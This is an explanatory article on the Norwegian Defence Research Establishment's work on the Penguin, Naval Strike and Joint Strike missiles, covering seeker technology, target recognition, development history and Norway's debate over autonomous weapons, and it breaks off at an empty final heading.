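# The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) and the Penguin, Naval Strike and Joint Strike Missiles

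## What is FFI, and what did it build for the Penguin missile?

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (Forsvarets forskningsinstitutt, FFI) is the state research institute for Norway's armed forces. It designed the Penguin, an anti-ship missile that entered Norwegian service in 1972 and homes in on its target's heat. FFI later did much of the early work on the target-finding part of the Naval Strike Missile (NSM). The air-launched Joint Strike Missile (JSM) is derived from the NSM. The Norwegian company Kongsberg makes all three missiles. Because they guide themselves to a target after launch, they have become examples in the debate over autonomous weapons in Norway and abroad.

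FFI grew out of the wartime work of a technical committee of the exiled Norwegian high command in London. The committee placed Norwegian scientists in British research institutes, and in autumn 1945 it proposed a permanent institute in Norway. Parliament approved the plan unanimously on 11 April 1946, which FFI counts as its founding date. The first departments worked in Horten, Oslo, Trondheim and Bergen. Most of them later moved to Kjeller, outside Oslo, where the first arrivals took over buildings the Germans had built during the occupation. According to FFI's fact sheet *Triaxial collaboration* (2015), the new institute had orders to modernise Norwegian industry and science as well as the armed forces. The duty to industry partly explains why a small country set out to build missiles.

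### Terne and the triangle model

FFI's first big weapon was Terne ("tern"), a rocket-borne anti-submarine depth charge. Work began in 1947, the year the defence minister found five million kroner for rocket technology. In spring 1950 the researchers launched their first rockets from Hallingskeid, on the Hardangervidda plateau, because they could dig them out of the deep snow and fire them again. *Terne*, a booklet in FFI's series on its own history, describes the project as the institute's first large collaboration between departments.

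Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms factory, produced the missile. Kongsberg's *In operation* lists an 1843 musket and the Krag-Jørgensen rifle among the factory's older products. Many Kongsberg engineers spent the first year in offices at FFI, and several FFI researchers later moved to Kongsberg, some permanently. FFI describes itself as having become Kongsberg's development department, with Kongsberg as its workshop.

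Terne worked well but sold badly. The United States bought two systems beyond those it had helped to fund, and West Germany bought two. *The making of Terne* (1990), a Norwegian defence-history study, says that Norway normally bought such equipment abroad and that there was no demand for the weapon at first, so FFI and its allies spent seven years persuading reluctant naval officers, officials and politicians. The study concludes that what they learned about winning support was "probably decisive" for the Penguin.

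Norwegians call this way of working the triangle model, which Bjørk, Iversen and colleagues (2018) describe in *Videreutvikling av forsvarssektorens innovasjonsmodell*. The armed forces define their needs and set the requirements. FFI works out what new technology can do for them, advises on purchases and sometimes develops the technology itself. Industry makes the product and sells it abroad, since the home market is usually too small to pay for it. FFI can therefore help to develop a weapon and then advise the state on whether to buy it. Bjørk and colleagues concede that close ties to industry can put FFI in a difficult position as a neutral adviser, but say that the parties have good experience of handling this. This is the parties' own assessment, as the defence ministry, its procurement agency, FFI and the industry association wrote and paid for the report together.

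### Small boats against an invasion fleet

In the late 1950s the Norwegian navy planned to meet a seaborne invasion with small, fast boats. The Storm class of gunboats was already being designed, but it had no suitable weapon. A torpedo could cripple a large transport or its escort, but the boat had to get too close to fire it. The 75 mm gun planned for the class had enough range but did too little damage. Naval officers took the problem to Hans Christian Christensen, who ran FFI's explosives department. This account comes from FFI's *Penguin*, a 2006 booklet that draws on former staff and is the fullest short history of the project. FFI's researchers also wanted another large project to build on Terne, which they expected to succeed, and to keep the departments working together.

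In 1959 Christensen asked the researcher Nils Grøholdt to lead a preliminary study, called FIX, of an autonomous rocket weapon. Grøholdt had only modest knowledge of the fields involved, but plenty of imagination and drive, and he finished the study in about a year with Tycho Jæger from the electronics side. They worked from the size of the boats, the likely ranges, the explosive force they needed and the possible means of guidance. Much of the necessary technology did not exist yet, so they had to guess what each field would deliver over the coming decade. Karl Holberg, who headed the electronics work, followed American developments to inform those guesses. The Penguin project started in 1961.

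### How a Penguin Mk 1 flew

Before launch, the boat's fire-control radar and sights measured the target, and a small digital computer turned the measurements into the data the missile needed: the target's position, speed and course, and the missile's own position and orientation. Each boat carried up to six missiles in sealed boxes on the after deck.

A starting motor then launched the missile, and a second motor kept it going. For most of the flight, the missile steered by inertial navigation. Gyroscopes tracked which way it was pointing, and accelerometers measured changes in its speed. The system added up these changes from a known starting point to calculate the missile's position without any outside signal. Errors added up too, so the parts had to be very precise. A laser altimeter measured the distance to the water so that the missile could stay at a fixed low height.

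The seeker switched on near the target's expected position. (A seeker is the sensor and processing in a missile's nose that find the target and steer towards it.) It took over the steering, raised the missile slightly, searched for the ship and guided the missile in a dive towards the ship's waterline. Four small fins near the nose, moved by a gas-driven mechanism, turned the missile.

The Penguin was a "fire-and-forget" missile, meaning that the crew had nothing more to do after launch. They could go on to attack other targets, according to a U.S. Navy fact file (2003). The missile's seeker had to find the ship by itself, after launch and some distance away. FFI's web history, *The Norwegian penguin can fly*, explains "fire-and-forget" as locking a target and then firing, which fits the Penguin poorly. That sequence is usual for air-to-air missiles, whose seekers already have the target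 in view when the pilot fires.

### Why heat and not radar

Heat-seeking missiles already existed when FFI started, but they were for shooting down aircraft, which is much easier than hitting ships. A ship stands out far less in infrared against the sea, particularly among islets and islands, than a jet engine does against the sky. Because the Penguin's seeker did not lock on before launch, it also had to pick out the ship unaided. Infrared seekers of that generation registered only hot points or areas, whereas the NSM's later seeker forms a picture.

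There was some scepticism at first, and FFI grants that a radar seeker would have been the safer choice because it could have built on known technology. But in narrow Norwegian waters, a radar seeker would have been much worse at telling a ship from its surroundings. The reference entry *Kongsberg AGM-119 Penguin* likewise explains that the fjords would have given the radars of the time too much clutter, meaning unwanted echoes. A ship can also detect a radar seeker's transmissions, whereas an infrared seeker is passive, so it transmits nothing and gives the ship less warning.

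Other countries used radar homing instead, as in the Soviet Styx, with which Egypt sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* in 1967, and the French Exocet, which entered service after the Penguin.

### What FFI made itself

FFI had to learn several trades to build the seeker. The detector, a small piece of semiconductor that responds to heat radiation, is sensitive enough only when cooled to around 80 kelvin, a little below −190 °C. FFI cooled it with liquid nitrogen inside a tiny glass vacuum flask, and built up its own glassblowing workshop to make the flasks. Its central workshop learned to machine infrared mirrors, and new laboratories produced the optical filters and detectors. *IR in Norway* (Haakenaasen and Lovold, 2003) traces the start of infrared technology in the country to FFI in the 1960s.

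The researchers flew the seeker on aircraft to find out how ships appeared to it. They first used an RF-84F jet and later a Twin Otter, a small propeller aircraft that carried the seeker in its nose and approached target ships along a path like the missile's. Inertial navigation was also new to FFI, though well established in the United States and Britain. The navigation unit was tested on a rocket sled at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico. The laser altimeter was new technology at the time.

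FFI contributed less to the fire-control computer than the Penguin booklet suggests. According to *Datateknologi*, another FFI booklet in the series, the first design was an analogue machine derived from Terne. The officer who had designed the Storm class rejected it as too heavy for the boat. A guest researcher at FFI then studied a digital version, the young company Norsk Data built a trial machine, and Kongsberg developed the SM 4, the computer that went to sea. FFI did build a different computer for the project, called SAM, to analyse the measurements that test missiles sent back by radio. Holberg liked to say afterwards that he had stolen the roughly 700,000 kroner for it from the Penguin budget. SAM ran from 1964, and in 1967 people from the group behind it helped to found Norsk Data.

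FFI's claim to have developed the first Penguin "in its entirety" is therefore somewhat overstated, since Kongsberg engineers worked on it at FFI from an early stage and the ammunition factory at Raufoss shared the work on the motor. Among outside sources, *Kongsberg AGM-119 Penguin* credits Kongsberg with the development, while the U.S. Navy says the missile was "developed by and for the Norwegian Navy". For Mk 1, at least, FFI's version is more convincing because the booklets detail who built which part.

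### Misfires and foreign money

American funds supported the first phase of the project to a considerable degree, and West Germany gave substantial support to the second.

The early firings, from a fort on the Hjeltefjord near Bergen, tested only the rocket, without seeker or guidance. The first rocket flew well, but the system for ending the flight failed and it sank in 100 metres of water. The second nearly hit a lighthouse. The next five flew normally, but the eighth swung about 30 degrees off course straight after launch. The crew released its emergency parachutes at once, but the hot exhaust burned through the straps. FFI decided that the fjord was too narrow and moved the trials, eventually to a permanent range at Vigdel on the open coast south of Stavanger. Once the seeker was on board, the researchers set out rafts with burning torches to see how it reacted, and later fired at discarded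 ships.

Development of Mk 1 ended in 1972, after about 185 staff-years at FFI. The web history's figure of "around one thousand man-hours" must be a mistake, since that is only some seven months' work for one person. The navy installed the system on 26 gunboats and five frigates, and Turkey bought a few.

### How the work moved to Kongsberg

The Penguin consists of separate modules, so later versions could keep some and replace others. Work on Mk 2 began as early as 1970, and Kongsberg had a far larger role than before. FFI concentrated on the guidance module, adding the ability to manoeuvre on the way to the target. It also kept the main responsibility for the seeker. Digital electronics replaced the seeker's older electronics, and a later model was better at ignoring decoys. The navy took over the test firings. In 1983 Kongsberg opened premises at Kjeller to be near FFI and the seeker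 work.

Mk 3 was for the F-16 fighter. An aircraft is already moving fast when it fires a missile, so the designers could leave out the starting motor and use the space for a larger main motor, which gave a much longer range. The missile could now also cross land on its way to the target.

| Version | Launched from | Range | Development | FFI staff-years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
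| Mk 1 | Ships | 20 km | 1961–72 | about 185 | 17 |
| Mk 2 | Ships | 30 km | 1970–86 | about 160 | 10 |
| Mk 3 | F-16 aircraft | over 40 km | 1976–89 | about 105 | 8 |
| Mk 2 Mod 7 | US Navy helicopters | 28 km | 1984–90 | no figure | – |

The staff-year figures come from FFI and the ranges from *Kongsberg AGM-119 Penguin*; the averages are simple division. They suggest that FFI's effort on each version fell by about half after Mk 1. But Mk 2 and Mk 3 overlapped for ten years, and together they would have occupied roughly as many people at FFI as Mk 1 had. So FFI stayed involved in the Penguin as Kongsberg grew, but did a narrower part of a bigger programme.

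The US Navy version started with trials of Mk 2, which met every requirement in firings off Cape Canaveral in 1981. Adapting the missile to helicopters took until 1990 and required folding wings, among other changes. In January of that year, at Wallops Island on the American east coast, the helicopter version turned earlier than its calculated path allowed, and the operator at the safety console destroyed it in flight. Helge Morsund, a Kongsberg engineer on the project, told FFI that the flight data showed some days later that the missile had worked as it should and the target vessel had drifted from its programmed position. The US Navy accepted the firing as a success. The remaining tests went well, and the Navy signed a contract on 5 October 1990, over the objections of several members of Congress.

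### "Fully autonomous"

FFI calls the Mk 1 "fullstendig autonom", fully autonomous, once it has left the firing vessel. It uses the same adjective for the weapon Christensen had in mind in 1959, long before the present dispute over what "autonomous" should mean in a weapon. In the booklet, the word comes straight after the description of navigation, search and dive, and means that the missile does these without steering, data or any other contact from the boat. The crew, not the missile, chose which ship to attack, and they entered that ship's position and movement. The seeker then had to find a ship's heat in the expected place and guide the missile into it. If it settled on the wrong ship or a warm rock, nobody on the boat could call the missile back.

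## How does the Naval Strike Missile recognise a ship, and which part came from FFI?

The Naval Strike Missile has such a long range that a moving target will have changed position by the time the missile arrives. An older Kongsberg brochure, *NSM-JSM Missiles*, gives a range of more than 100 nautical miles, or 185 km. Kongsberg's product page *Naval Strike Missile (NSM)* describes the speed as "high subsonic", which is consistent with 300 metres per second. At that speed the missile takes a little over ten minutes to fly 185 km, while a ship doing 30 knots sails about 9.5 km. If the crew firing the missile doesn't know the ship's course, the ship could be anywhere in a circle of roughly 280 square kilometres, which may also contain ferries and fishing boats. Over the 20 km range of the first Penguin, at the same missile speed, the ship would move only about one kilometre. Kongsberg's *Precision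 Strike against Sea & Land* (2026) gives ranges beyond 300 km. A flight of 300 km would take nearly 17 minutes, and the ship would sail more than 15 km in that time.

The crew will usually know something about the ship's course and can send the missile to its expected position. But the ship may turn, and in 2014 the NSM still had no data link for correcting its aim in flight (Kongsberg planned to add the one it was developing for the JSM). The missile therefore has to search an area and distinguish its target from everything else there. The early Penguin's seeker could find a ship but could hardly identify its type. The NSM's imaging infrared seeker produces a heat picture of the scene, which automatic target recognition software compares with stored descriptions of ships to identify objects. Kongsberg calls this "autonomous target recognition".

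The US Navy tested the missile against a moving ship in September 2014. The Navy had asked for a shot from the USS Coronado at a range of 100 nautical miles, according to Kongsberg's *NSM US Navy Littoral Combat Ship* (2014). A Navy photo caption reposted by StrategyPage (2014) reports "a direct hit on a mobile ship target", but does not give the distance or the number of other ships nearby.

### Tanks before ships

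FFI began programming computers to recognise targets in the 1970s, starting with tanks. *Billedbehandling og mønstergjenkjenning* ("Image processing and pattern recognition"), another booklet in the institute's series on its own history, describes this work. FFI's weapons department wanted an anti-tank weapon that would steer itself. One of its researchers studied ways to detect a tank at a distance, including by sound and ground tremors, and found heat the most promising. In 1974 a student, Stein Grinaker, wrote his thesis on pattern recognition at FFI. The institute hired him, and by 1988 the group that formed around this work had nearly 20 people.

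Their first large project, IRIS, ran from March 1978 to October 1982 and produced a design for an anti-tank missile with a range of 1,500 to 2,000 metres. The seeker would send its infrared picture to the gunner's sight. Once the gunner brought the target into the field of view, the seeker would lock on to it, and he could check that it had picked the right object before he fired. The missile would then guide itself. The gunner could make this check because the target was in view at launch. When the target is a ship 185 km away, the seeker has no picture of it until long after launch, so no one can check the lock before firing.

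To develop the software, the researchers needed pictures of tanks in all sorts of weather. In 1980–81 they took infrared recordings of a Leopard 1 at three places in Norway and in every season, while instruments inside the tank logged its condition. This gave them a database of 15,000 images, each only 64 by 64 pixels. FFI concluded that the weapon was feasible, but Norway could not make the detectors and had no secure supply of them. The institute expected an American project to meet the need sooner, but a similar weapon, the American Javelin, took nearly 20 years to appear.

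SESAM, which started in 1983, was a minefield controlled by cameras. A computer analysed the pictures, picked out moving objects and sorted them into heavy tanks, infantry fighting vehicles, other vehicles and other objects. It tracked several at once, even when they were briefly hidden. When a target came within reach of a mine, the computer could set the mine off or wait until as many vehicles as possible had entered the field. No gunner confirmed the target, and FFI and the army came to regard SESAM as much as an autonomous anti-tank weapon as a mine system.

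FFI demonstrated SESAM to the army's leadership at Trandum in October 1988, using lasers and firecrackers in place of mines. Nothing worked five minutes before the start, but the researchers found the fault with two minutes to go, and nearly all the "mines" then hit. The army had set aside about 600 million kroner for the system in its long-term plans, but dropped it in 1992 against FFI's advice.

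BASIS came closest to the problem of recognising ships. Norway and Britain signed an agreement at the end of 1988 to develop an imaging infrared seeker and its software, and to test them from aircraft against targets at sea and on land. Three years later the British had still not begun real development. The two sides ended the cooperation on 2 July 1992, and FFI finished a reduced version alone, without the flight tests. FFI built an advanced seeker around a French detector, and the British research agency later bought one.

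The BASIS software matched a stored model of a ship to an infrared picture. It first searched the whole picture for characteristic features, typically warm areas such as an engine room or a radar dome. It then formed about a dozen hypotheses, each matching a warm area to a particular part of the ship. Each hypothesis implied a position and heading for the ship, so the program could use the model to predict where some easily visible straight edges should be, and look for them. Confidence in a hypothesis rose when the program found an expected edge and fell when it did not. The program eliminated the wrong hypotheses one by one, while the right one gave an increasingly accurate estimate of the ship's position and heading.

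This work was probably not the origin of the NSM's recognition software, although FFI was working on a seeker for the missile in the same years. FFI writes that neither the new anti-ship missiles nor the new missile boats benefited much from BASIS, and regrets that the method never came into practical use. This may be partly because IRIS and SESAM belonged to the weapons department, while the electronics department led the work on the NSM. The two departments shared BASIS, but their cooperation faded soon afterwards. Paul Narum, a research director, sat on the BASIS steering committee and took over responsibility for the Penguin work in 1991, so at least one manager knew both sides well. Some experience may have passed between the departments, but FFI's histories do not describe any.

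### FFI's work on the NSM

The NSM began with the navy's plans for new missile boats. The navy set out its aims in 1986, finished the requirements for boats and missiles in 1987, and then had its supply command compare possible missiles. FFI estimates that it spent about 200 staff-years supporting this work, slightly more than it spent on the whole of the Penguin Mk 1, but most of that time went into comparing technical and operational concepts for the missile. The researchers also studied wings, engines, launch boxes and a more powerful warhead, so the estimate covers more than the seeker.

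New technology could improve the seeker more than any other part of the missile, and FFI started work on it in 1987. The researchers made infrared recordings of different types of vessel, from aircraft and from land, in the kinds of waters where the missile would have to find them. They built a demonstration model of an imaging seeker and flew it on the Twin Otter that had carried the Penguin's seekers. They also built up a group to process the detailed images the seeker would produce. By the end of this work, they could specify what the seeker had to do and much of its technical design.

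In 1992 the navy began preparing a contract with Kongsberg, then called Norsk Forsvarsteknologi. Kongsberg won the development contract in 1996, and the missile was its project from then on. FFI kept flying seekers until the air force disposed of the Twin Otter in 2000. The navy, the air force and Kongsberg then continued the flights with an F-5 fighter. The NSM first hit a target in a test in 2005. In 2006 FFI expected development to end around the new year, but it still had considerable work to do on evaluating and improving the seeker. The missile entered Norwegian service in 2012. FFI has also tested it for the armed forces and developed tactics for its use.

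On its website FFI claims more than this, saying that it developed the missile's target recognition, which it calls "the eye of the missile". The early work makes this plausible, since FFI had the recordings, a working demonstrator and an image-processing group before Kongsberg had a development contract. But FFI does not say how much of the software in today's missiles it contributed. In its strategy document, *UTSYN 2021 2024*, it claims only a "central role" in Norwegian missiles over several decades. Kongsberg tends to describe the work as cooperation. When it signed contracts in 2021 for new NSMs and for extending the life of Norway's old ones, it called its collaboration with the armed forces and FFI the key to developing such systems.

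### From photograph to aim point

The most detailed public description of the recognition process comes from a sales presentation that Kongsberg (2014) gave in March of that year at the Precision Strike Annual Review, an American defence-industry meeting. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems*, a 2017 report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), bases its account on the slides. SIPRI's version differs from them in a few places, and some of the differences affect how much the missile appears to do by itself.

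To prepare the missile to recognise a ship, an operator on the ground or on board starts with a picture of the ship, which can be a photograph, line drawing, silhouette or infrared image. Kongsberg mentions Jane's, the publisher of reference books on warships, as a source. Software helps the operator mark the ship's outline and waterline. The operator then chooses an aim point and how the fuze should behave, and the finished template goes into the target library, the stored set of ship models.

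SIPRI writes that operators turn photographs into silhouettes and "3-D IR models". Kongsberg mentions an infrared image as one possible starting point, but no three-dimensional models. SIPRI may still be right, because a ship can lie at any angle to the approaching missile. A single flat outline would match from only one side, whereas software can rotate a three-dimensional model to any angle. The BASIS program also had to estimate which way the ship was pointing.

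The operator then plans the particular attack by setting zones where the missile may or may not attack, areas it must not fly over, and limits on its altitude. The operator also chooses what to prioritise, such as a short flight or a low risk of detection, and can set the maximum search area and the direction of approach. The system uses these settings to draw up a plan in less than five seconds. Alternatively, the operator can sketch the route by hand. In an emergency launch, the missile flies straight along a given bearing with no target data. Kongsberg does not explain what the seeker looks for in that case.

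SIPRI draws on the same slides when it writes that the missile "reportedly can decide whether to engage" according to the situation and the operator's criteria. But Kongsberg lists these items under mission planning, with the hand-drawn route as the alternative. They seem to describe how a computer prepares the attack before launch, rather than an in-flight decision about whether to attack.

After launch, the missile navigates inertially, aided by GPS and by comparing the terrain below with stored data. Kongsberg describes the seeker as a cooled sensor that scans in two infrared bands and combines a wide field of view with high resolution. Like the Penguin's seeker, it transmits nothing. It looks for objects that could be ships, and the software compares their features with the templates and rejects any that do not fit the assigned type. Neither Kongsberg nor SIPRI explains how the software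 makes the comparison or how close a match has to be. SIPRI says the missile probably has rules for choosing among several suitable targets, but that these are classified.

A successful comparison identifies a ship's class, meaning a group of ships built to the same design. The missile can distinguish one type of frigate from another, but it can't distinguish two sister ships by class alone, even if they belong to different navies. Avoiding the wrong ship then depends on the zones and the search area, which in turn depend on what the operator knew before launch.

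Finally, the missile steers for a particular point on the ship. According to a Kongsberg slide, the default point comes from an assessment in the target library of where that ship is vulnerable, and the operator can choose another. The seeker then finds and follows the point in the picture. On that description, people choose the point in advance, whereas SIPRI writes that the missile can "decide how to engage the target" by choosing the best point of impact and a suitable fuze setting. Kongsberg's earlier, less specific list of features does include a "seeker generated aim point".

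### "Close to zero"

Kongsberg told the same meeting that target recognition gives "close to zero probability for inadvertently attacking a civilian ship". SIPRI repeats this as the manufacturer's claim. Kongsberg did not give a figure for the probability or the conditions under which the claim holds. It goes further on its current product page, stating that the recognition "ensures that the correct target is detected, recognized and hit".

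The slides list several test firings in California between 2006 and 2011, and six at Andøya in northern Norway in 2012 and 2013, which tested target recognition and whether the missile respected "no attack" zones. But Kongsberg gives no recognition results from these firings and does not say whether any civilian ships, or stand-ins for them, were within the seeker's view.

Six firings would be too few to prove the claim in any case. If a missile makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, the highest error rate *p* compatible with that record at the 95 per cent confidence level satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For six trials, *p* is about 39 per cent. Getting it below 1 per cent takes about 300 faultless trials. Firing that many missiles would be too expensive, but an aircraft can carry the seeker past ships as often as needed, as the Twin Otter and the F-5 did. The developers may well have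 enough data from such flights and from simulations, but neither Kongsberg nor FFI appears to have published any.

A low risk to civilian ships also means little without a figure for how often the missile hits the right ship, because software that requires a closer match accepts fewer wrong ships but misses more right ones. FFI has published both kinds of figure for OPAK, a camera system that grew out of SESAM and guards military bases. In formal tests, OPAK detected 98 per cent of intruders and gave 0.38 false alarms per camera per day. No comparable figures for the NSM are public.

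### Templates or machine learning?

Kongsberg's 2014 presentation describes templates that an operator prepares for each ship. It does not mention machine learning, in which a program works out its own criteria from many examples, and the possibility of adding a ship from a single photograph or drawing also suggests that the missile does not use it. The difference matters to anyone who has to approve the weapon, because an operator can look at a template and see what the missile is supposed to find, while it is much harder to tell which features a trained network relies on.

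This evidence doesn't show which method the missile uses now. In 2014 Kongsberg was already planning a mid-life update and target recognition for land attack, and the seeker's software may have changed a good deal since. The 2026 brochure still lists "Autonomous Target Recognition" as a main feature, but the term could describe either method. Naval Today's *Danmark buys more NSMs from Kongsberg* (2026) reports that Denmark ordered more of the missiles in October for coastal defence, in a deal worth about 400 million kroner.

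FFI and Kongsberg have renewed their framework agreement, which now allows broader cooperation. Digi.no's *Kongsberg og FFI styrker samarbeidet* gives missile seeker technology as an example of what the two have developed together. In 2022 FFI wrote that its researchers were ready to start on the missiles that will follow the NSM and JSM.

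## What does the Joint Strike Missile add, and why did it cause a dispute in Norway?

The Joint Strike Missile (JSM) is a version of the NSM that fits inside a fighter aircraft. The F-35 is hard to see on radar, but missiles hanging under its wings would reflect radar signals and reveal the aircraft. Kongsberg therefore designed the JSM for the F-35's two internal weapons bays, each of which holds one missile. The JSM is four metres long and weighs about 400 kg. The Norwegian Government (2014) published the fullest official description in May of that year, when it asked parliament for money to finish the missile.

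The government gave the JSM's range as more than 150 nautical miles (278 km), one and a half times Kongsberg's older figure for the NSM. Kongsberg now lists longer ranges for both missiles. Its current product page, *Joint strike missile (JSM)*, gives over 350 km for the JSM, and its 2026 brochure gives more than 300 km for the NSM.

The JSM can also attack targets on land, where its seeker picks out the exact point to hit. The NSM's seeker could not do this in 2014. A building is easier to find than a ship because it does not move after the crew plans the attack. But other buildings are often close by, and the government did not explain how the missile distinguishes the target from them.

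### What people can do after launch

The JSM has a data link, a radio connection that lets people communicate with the missile after launch and give it a new target. Nobody could call back a Penguin after launch, and in 2014 a crew could not redirect an NSM in flight.

*Groundbreaking military cooperation between the US and Norway* (Norwegian Armed Forces, 2025) gives the fullest public account of how Norway might use such a link. It describes "network weapons", which military personnel can steer onto a new course, send to a different target, hold back or stop. The armed forces began developing a system to control these weapons in 2019, partly because they were about to receive the JSM. On 14 May 2025, two American F-15E fighters dropped two glide bombs off Andøya in northern Norway. Norwegian soldiers took control of the bombs through Link 16, a military data network, and steered them to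 targets the soldiers had chosen. A P-8 patrol aircraft and other sensors sent updates during the flight.

The test used American bombs, so it is only indirect evidence of what a crew can do with a JSM. Neither the government nor the armed forces explain what the missile does if the connection fails, or whether it sends back its infrared picture. If it does, an operator could check the target shortly before impact, much as the gunner in FFI's anti-tank project could before firing. Without the picture, the operator can still stop an attack, but has to rely on other sensors to know that something is wrong. Neither account describes a rule that the missile must wait for a person's approval.

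### FFI's part

Very little has been published about FFI's work on the JSM. When Kongsberg announced the production contract in October 2021, it credited its partnership with the armed forces and FFI in defining, developing and testing the missile. Shephard Media's *Norwegian F-35As to carry Joint Strike Missile* quotes Kongsberg as calling the partnership a "critical factor" in developing such an advanced missile. Kongsberg did not say which parts FFI worked on. The government's long 2014 description names only Kongsberg and the armed forces as partners and does not mention FFI.

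FFI does not seem to have published an account of the JSM comparable to its detailed history of the Penguin or its shorter account of the NSM, perhaps partly because the JSM had barely begun when FFI wrote its history booklets. The JSM also builds on the NSM, so it probably benefited from FFI's early work on the NSM's seeker without that work having to be repeated. The armed forces credit their own experimentation group, NOBLE, and the software company Teleplan with the system for controlling network weapons.

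### From bill to export orders

The government dates the start of development to 2004. Kongsberg's president, Eirik Lie, gave 2008 in a statement that appears in Defense Advancement's *Joint Strike Missiles for Norwegian F-35A Fleet* (2021). The difference may come from whether one counts the early studies.

On 23 May 2014 the government presented a bill for nearly 3.7 billion kroner to pay for the third and final phase of development. The phase had become about a billion kroner more expensive than planned because Kongsberg had to build more test missiles, do more work to prepare them and write more documentation. Norway had last developed an air-launched missile, the much simpler Penguin, more than 20 years earlier. The government had also failed to find another country to share the cost of fitting the JSM to the F-35, which added about 1.15 billion kroner. Its estimate for the whole programme,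 including the missiles, rose from about 6 billion to 8.2 billion kroner.

The Nordic Page's *Norway and Australia sign JSM-agreement* (2015) reports that Australia agreed the following year to finance a new capability for the seeker, and to share the integration costs if it later bought the missile. The government had expected the final phase to end in 2017, but Kongsberg completed development only with the production contract of 2021, worth 3.95 billion kroner. Norway received its first JSM on 28 April 2025 at Ørland air base, according to Airforce Technology (2025).

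By then the missile had foreign buyers, including the US Air Force. Evertiq's *Kongsberg får ny JSM-order från amerikanska flygvapnet* (2026) reports that the Air Force ordered more in June 2026 for about 2.7 billion kroner, with deliveries until the end of 2029. At the end of that month Kongsberg signed a 4.7 billion kroner contract with a country it did not name. Tu.no's *Kongsberg-ordre verdt 4,7 milliarder for Joint Strike Missile til nytt land* lists that country as the sixth buyer, after Norway, Japan, Australia, the United States and Germany. Germany may also put the missile on its P-8 patrol aircraft, according to a newspaper report relayed by Brombach (2026) in *Avis*.

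Norway and Germany are developing a successor to the NSM called 3SM Tyrfing (3SM is short for "Super Sonic Strike Missile"). Kongsberg will lead the development, and the Norwegian Ministry of Defence expects the missile to be ready in 2035, for use on Norwegian and German naval vessels among others (*Norway will develop a new super missile*, 2023). The ministry does not mention a role for FFI, but FFI probably has one, since it wrote in 2022 that its researchers were ready to start on the next missiles.

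### The call for a debate

The bill of May 2014 came as autonomous weapons were becoming a political issue. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants to ban lethal autonomous weapons, had started in April 2013. Experts were due to discuss these weapons in Geneva in the same month as the bill, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), according to *Defining the Scope of Autonomy* (2014), a policy brief from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO).

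Alexander Harang of the Norwegian Peace League, who was also active in the campaign, contacted all the political parties that spring. He wanted parliament to debate how international law applied to such weapons before Kongsberg finished developing the JSM, and he thought guidelines should come before the technology had gone too far. The bill was a natural occasion for this debate because it paid for the last phase of development. The debate never took place, according to The Local's *Norway's 'killer robot' technology under fire*, the main English-language account of the dispute. One question the article raises is who would be responsible if the weapon made a mistake or carried out an unlawful attack.

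The Local is less reliable on the details. It reports that the government had decided to give Kongsberg another 2.2 billion kroner to develop the missile, but that figure matches the rise in the estimate for the whole programme, and about half of the rise was for fitting the missile to the F-35. The article also says that the JSM can "make decisions to kill without human interference", but cites no technical source.

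Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had called for a moratorium on what he called "lethal autonomous robotics". He told Norwegian media that "the weapon becomes the warrior", and that a large arms exporter like Norway should pay particular attention to the ethics. His quoted remarks are about such weapons in general, not the JSM.

Kongsberg's communications director, Ronny Lie, told the news agency NTB in an emailed reply that "remotely controlled solutions" had become more important and that Norwegian industry needed to take part in developing them. This did not address the critics' concern about a missile that finds its target without remote control. Lie added that Kongsberg followed the authorities' rules and that it was not the company's job to consider questions of international law. He was right that states have the duty to review new weapons, but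 his reply left the government to answer the critics.

### The minister's answer

On 7 October 2014 Kåre Simensen, a member of parliament, asked the defence minister, Ine Eriksen Søreide, what the government would do about the challenges that advanced weapons pose for the law of war. He also asked what she thought of Heyns's moratorium. The parliamentary record, Stortinget's *Spørsmål til skriftlig besvarelse med svar* (2014), contains his question and her answer of 15 October. The Local presents the exchange as part of the dispute over the JSM, but neither Simensen nor Søreide mentioned the missile.

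Søreide replied that the existing law applies in full to new weapons. The relevant rules are in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and states had written many of them in general terms because they knew that weapons would change. The remaining task was to work out how to apply them, and Norway was taking part in the talks in Geneva. She thought a moratorium would serve little purpose, partly because it was very unclear what the term "lethal autonomous robotics" covered. She also wrote that no one had yet developed technology that could conceivably fall under it. Finally, she pointed to Norway's strict export controls and its duty to legally review every new weapon that the armed forces consider buying.

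Her two objections to the moratorium are hard to reconcile. If it is very unclear what a term covers, ruling out every existing weapon requires showing that none fits any reasonable definition of it. The most common definition of an autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Five months earlier, her own government had described the JSM in terms close to this. It compared the missile to "a small autonomous aircraft" and explained that the seeker starts looking for the target as the missile approaches the area. The seeker could recognise many kinds of target, and the missile would not attack until it had recognised and classified one.

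In March 2014 Kongsberg had also advertised "autonomous target recognition" for the NSM at an American industry meeting. The NSM had been in Norwegian service since 2012, so Søreide could not have objected that it was unfinished, as she could have with the JSM. She also wrote that autonomous weapons did not exist as a concept when states drew up the 1977 rules. Yet FFI calls even the Penguin of 1972 "fully autonomous", so whether her claim holds depends on how "autonomous" is defined.

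A better defence of Søreide's answer would be that the crew selects the target and the missile only finds it, since people set the type of target and the limits of the search before launch. She may have had this in mind, but she did not say it. Kongsberg has since made this argument harder to make by writing, in a statement on the US Air Force's purchase, that the JSM "can engage targets based on a pre-defined set of Rules-of-Engagement". Rules of engagement normally set out when soldiers may use force. Kongsberg may mean only the settings that the operator enters, but the wording suggests that the missile applies general rules to whatever it finds.

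The following month, Markoff (2014) brought the subject to a much larger audience with *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill*, an article in *The New York Times*. It opened with an American test off California in autumn 2013, in which a B-1 bomber launched an experimental missile. Operators directed the missile for the first half of its flight. It then broke off communication, chose one of three ships without human oversight and hit an unmanned freighter. If the operators had loaded a description of the freighter beforehand, one could again argue that they had selected the target. Even so, Søreide's statement that no relevant technology existed was too sweeping, because a missile had picked out one ship among several a year before she wrote it.

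### What parliament asked for

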